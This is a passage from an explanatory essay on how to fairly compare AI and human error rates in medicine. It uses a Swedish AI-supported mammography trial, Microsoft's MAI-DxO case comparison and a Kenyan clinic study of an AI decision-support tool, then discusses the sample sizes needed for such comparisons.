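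Waymo's researchers can adjust only for differences they think of and can find data on, whereas random allocation also balances differences nobody has thought of. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

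A radiologist who misses a cancer doesn't know it, so a count of mistakes on the day would be useless. The researchers waited instead for *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. The *sensitivity* of screening is then the share of all these cancers that it found:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
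|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women (calculated) | 6.4 | 5.0 |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain the difference. The trial met its goal of showing that screening with AI was not appreciably worse. This matters because AI also cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%, according to interim results repeated in ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

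The benefit of the higher sensitivity is uncertain. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Determining how many there were of each will require longer follow-up.

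This trial's result applies to a whole care system, including the radiologists, the software and the rules for who reads what. It doesn't give an error rate for the AI alone, and a health service choosing between the two kinds of screening doesn't need one. A clinic that used the same software to replace both radiologists could not rely on the result.

### Doctors and AI on the same simulated cases

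Researchers can also match the tasks exactly by giving AI and people the same cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both started each case with limited information and had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis.

| Share of diagnoses correct | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Difference |
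|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The gap between physicians and the AI depends on which cases are used. It was smaller on typical cases, where physicians did better than on the other cases and the AI did slightly worse, so a hospital shouldn't expect the larger gap in its emergency department.

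Working conditions probably matter as much. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes an earlier version of the test in which physicians could not look anything up and got only 20% of the journal cases right. In the new study, physicians had reference materials and got 36% right. The physicians and cases may also have differed, but the ban on reference materials surely made physicians look worse than they are at work. A generalist can also call a specialist about a difficult case, and even the new test doesn't measure how well the two would do together.

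Because the patients were simulated, the study could not measure outcomes such as bleeding after an unnecessary biopsy or getting worse while waiting for a scan. It supports the claim that MAI-DxO makes far fewer diagnostic errors than generalists working alone on cases like these. Estimating lives saved would also require tracing the steps from a diagnostic error to patient harm, including the doctor's part in them.

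### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model tool called AI Consult in ordinary practice. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and raises an alert if something looks wrong, and the clinician decides what to do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, took part in the study.

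Independent physicians then reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These improvements are smaller than a laboratory score might suggest, but they include visits where busy clinicians ignored the advice. The reviewers could judge only the notes, so better record-keeping may explain some of the difference.

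The clinics measured outcomes by asking patients afterwards how they were. With the tool, 3.8% said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the study would have needed answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, more than half of all the visits. The result is therefore compatible with either a useful benefit or none. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large drop in errors may hardly change how many feel better.

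The study supports a claim about errors found in the records of clinicians who have the tool, but it does not settle the claim about patients' health.

### Conditions for a matched comparison

These studies use very different methods but mostly meet the same conditions. A published error rate per prompt meets few of them, though several depend only on how researchers collect it:

| Condition | How the studies meet it | Could an error rate per prompt meet it? |
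|---|---|---|
| The same unit of work | Miles, women screened, cases or visits | Yes, if researchers sample whole tasks, however many prompts each one takes |
| The same mix of cases | Weighting by place and hour, random allocation, or identical cases | Yes, if people answer a random sample of what users really ask |
| The same definition of failure | Injuries, cancers, wrong diagnoses or errors in the notes | Yes, if the same graders mark both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them |
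| An equal chance of noticing failures | A correction for unreported crashes, or follow-up until the next screening | Partly, because graders may overlook different mistakes in fluent AI answers and in hasty human ones |
| A realistic alternative | Local drivers, two radiologists, or clinicians without the tool | Yes, if the people are those who would otherwise do the work, with their usual resources |
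| Enough failures to compare | Millions of miles or thousands of patients | Yes for common errors, but rarely for dangerous ones |

The main weakness of OpenAI's 4.8% major-error rate for GPT-5 Thinking is that nobody else answered the same questions. OpenAI could take a sample of ChatGPT questions, remove private details, and pay suitable professionals to answer them with web access. Human experts should grade both sets of answers, since an AI grader might share the model's mistakes. Readers could then judge the 4.8% without comparing it to airline accident rates. It would look good if the professionals made major errors in 8% of answers, and poor if they made them in 1%.

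The rarer the errors, the more answers need to be graded. A health service might be considering a chatbot to answer questions about medicines at night. If the chatbot makes a mistake in 4% of answers and the pharmacists in 6%, the service needs about 1,900 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it counts only dangerous answers, and the chatbot gives two per 1,000 and the pharmacists three, it needs about 39,000 from each. It could reduce that number by sampling more heavily from risky topics and correcting for this afterwards.

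To find out what happened to the callers, which grading answers can't show, the service would have to assign callers at random to the chatbot or a pharmacist and check hospital records later, much as the Swedish researchers waited for cancers to appear. If one dangerous answer in ten put someone in hospital, the trial would compare two admissions per 10,000 callers with three, and would need about 390,000 callers in each group. A national telephone line might enrol that many in a few years, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.
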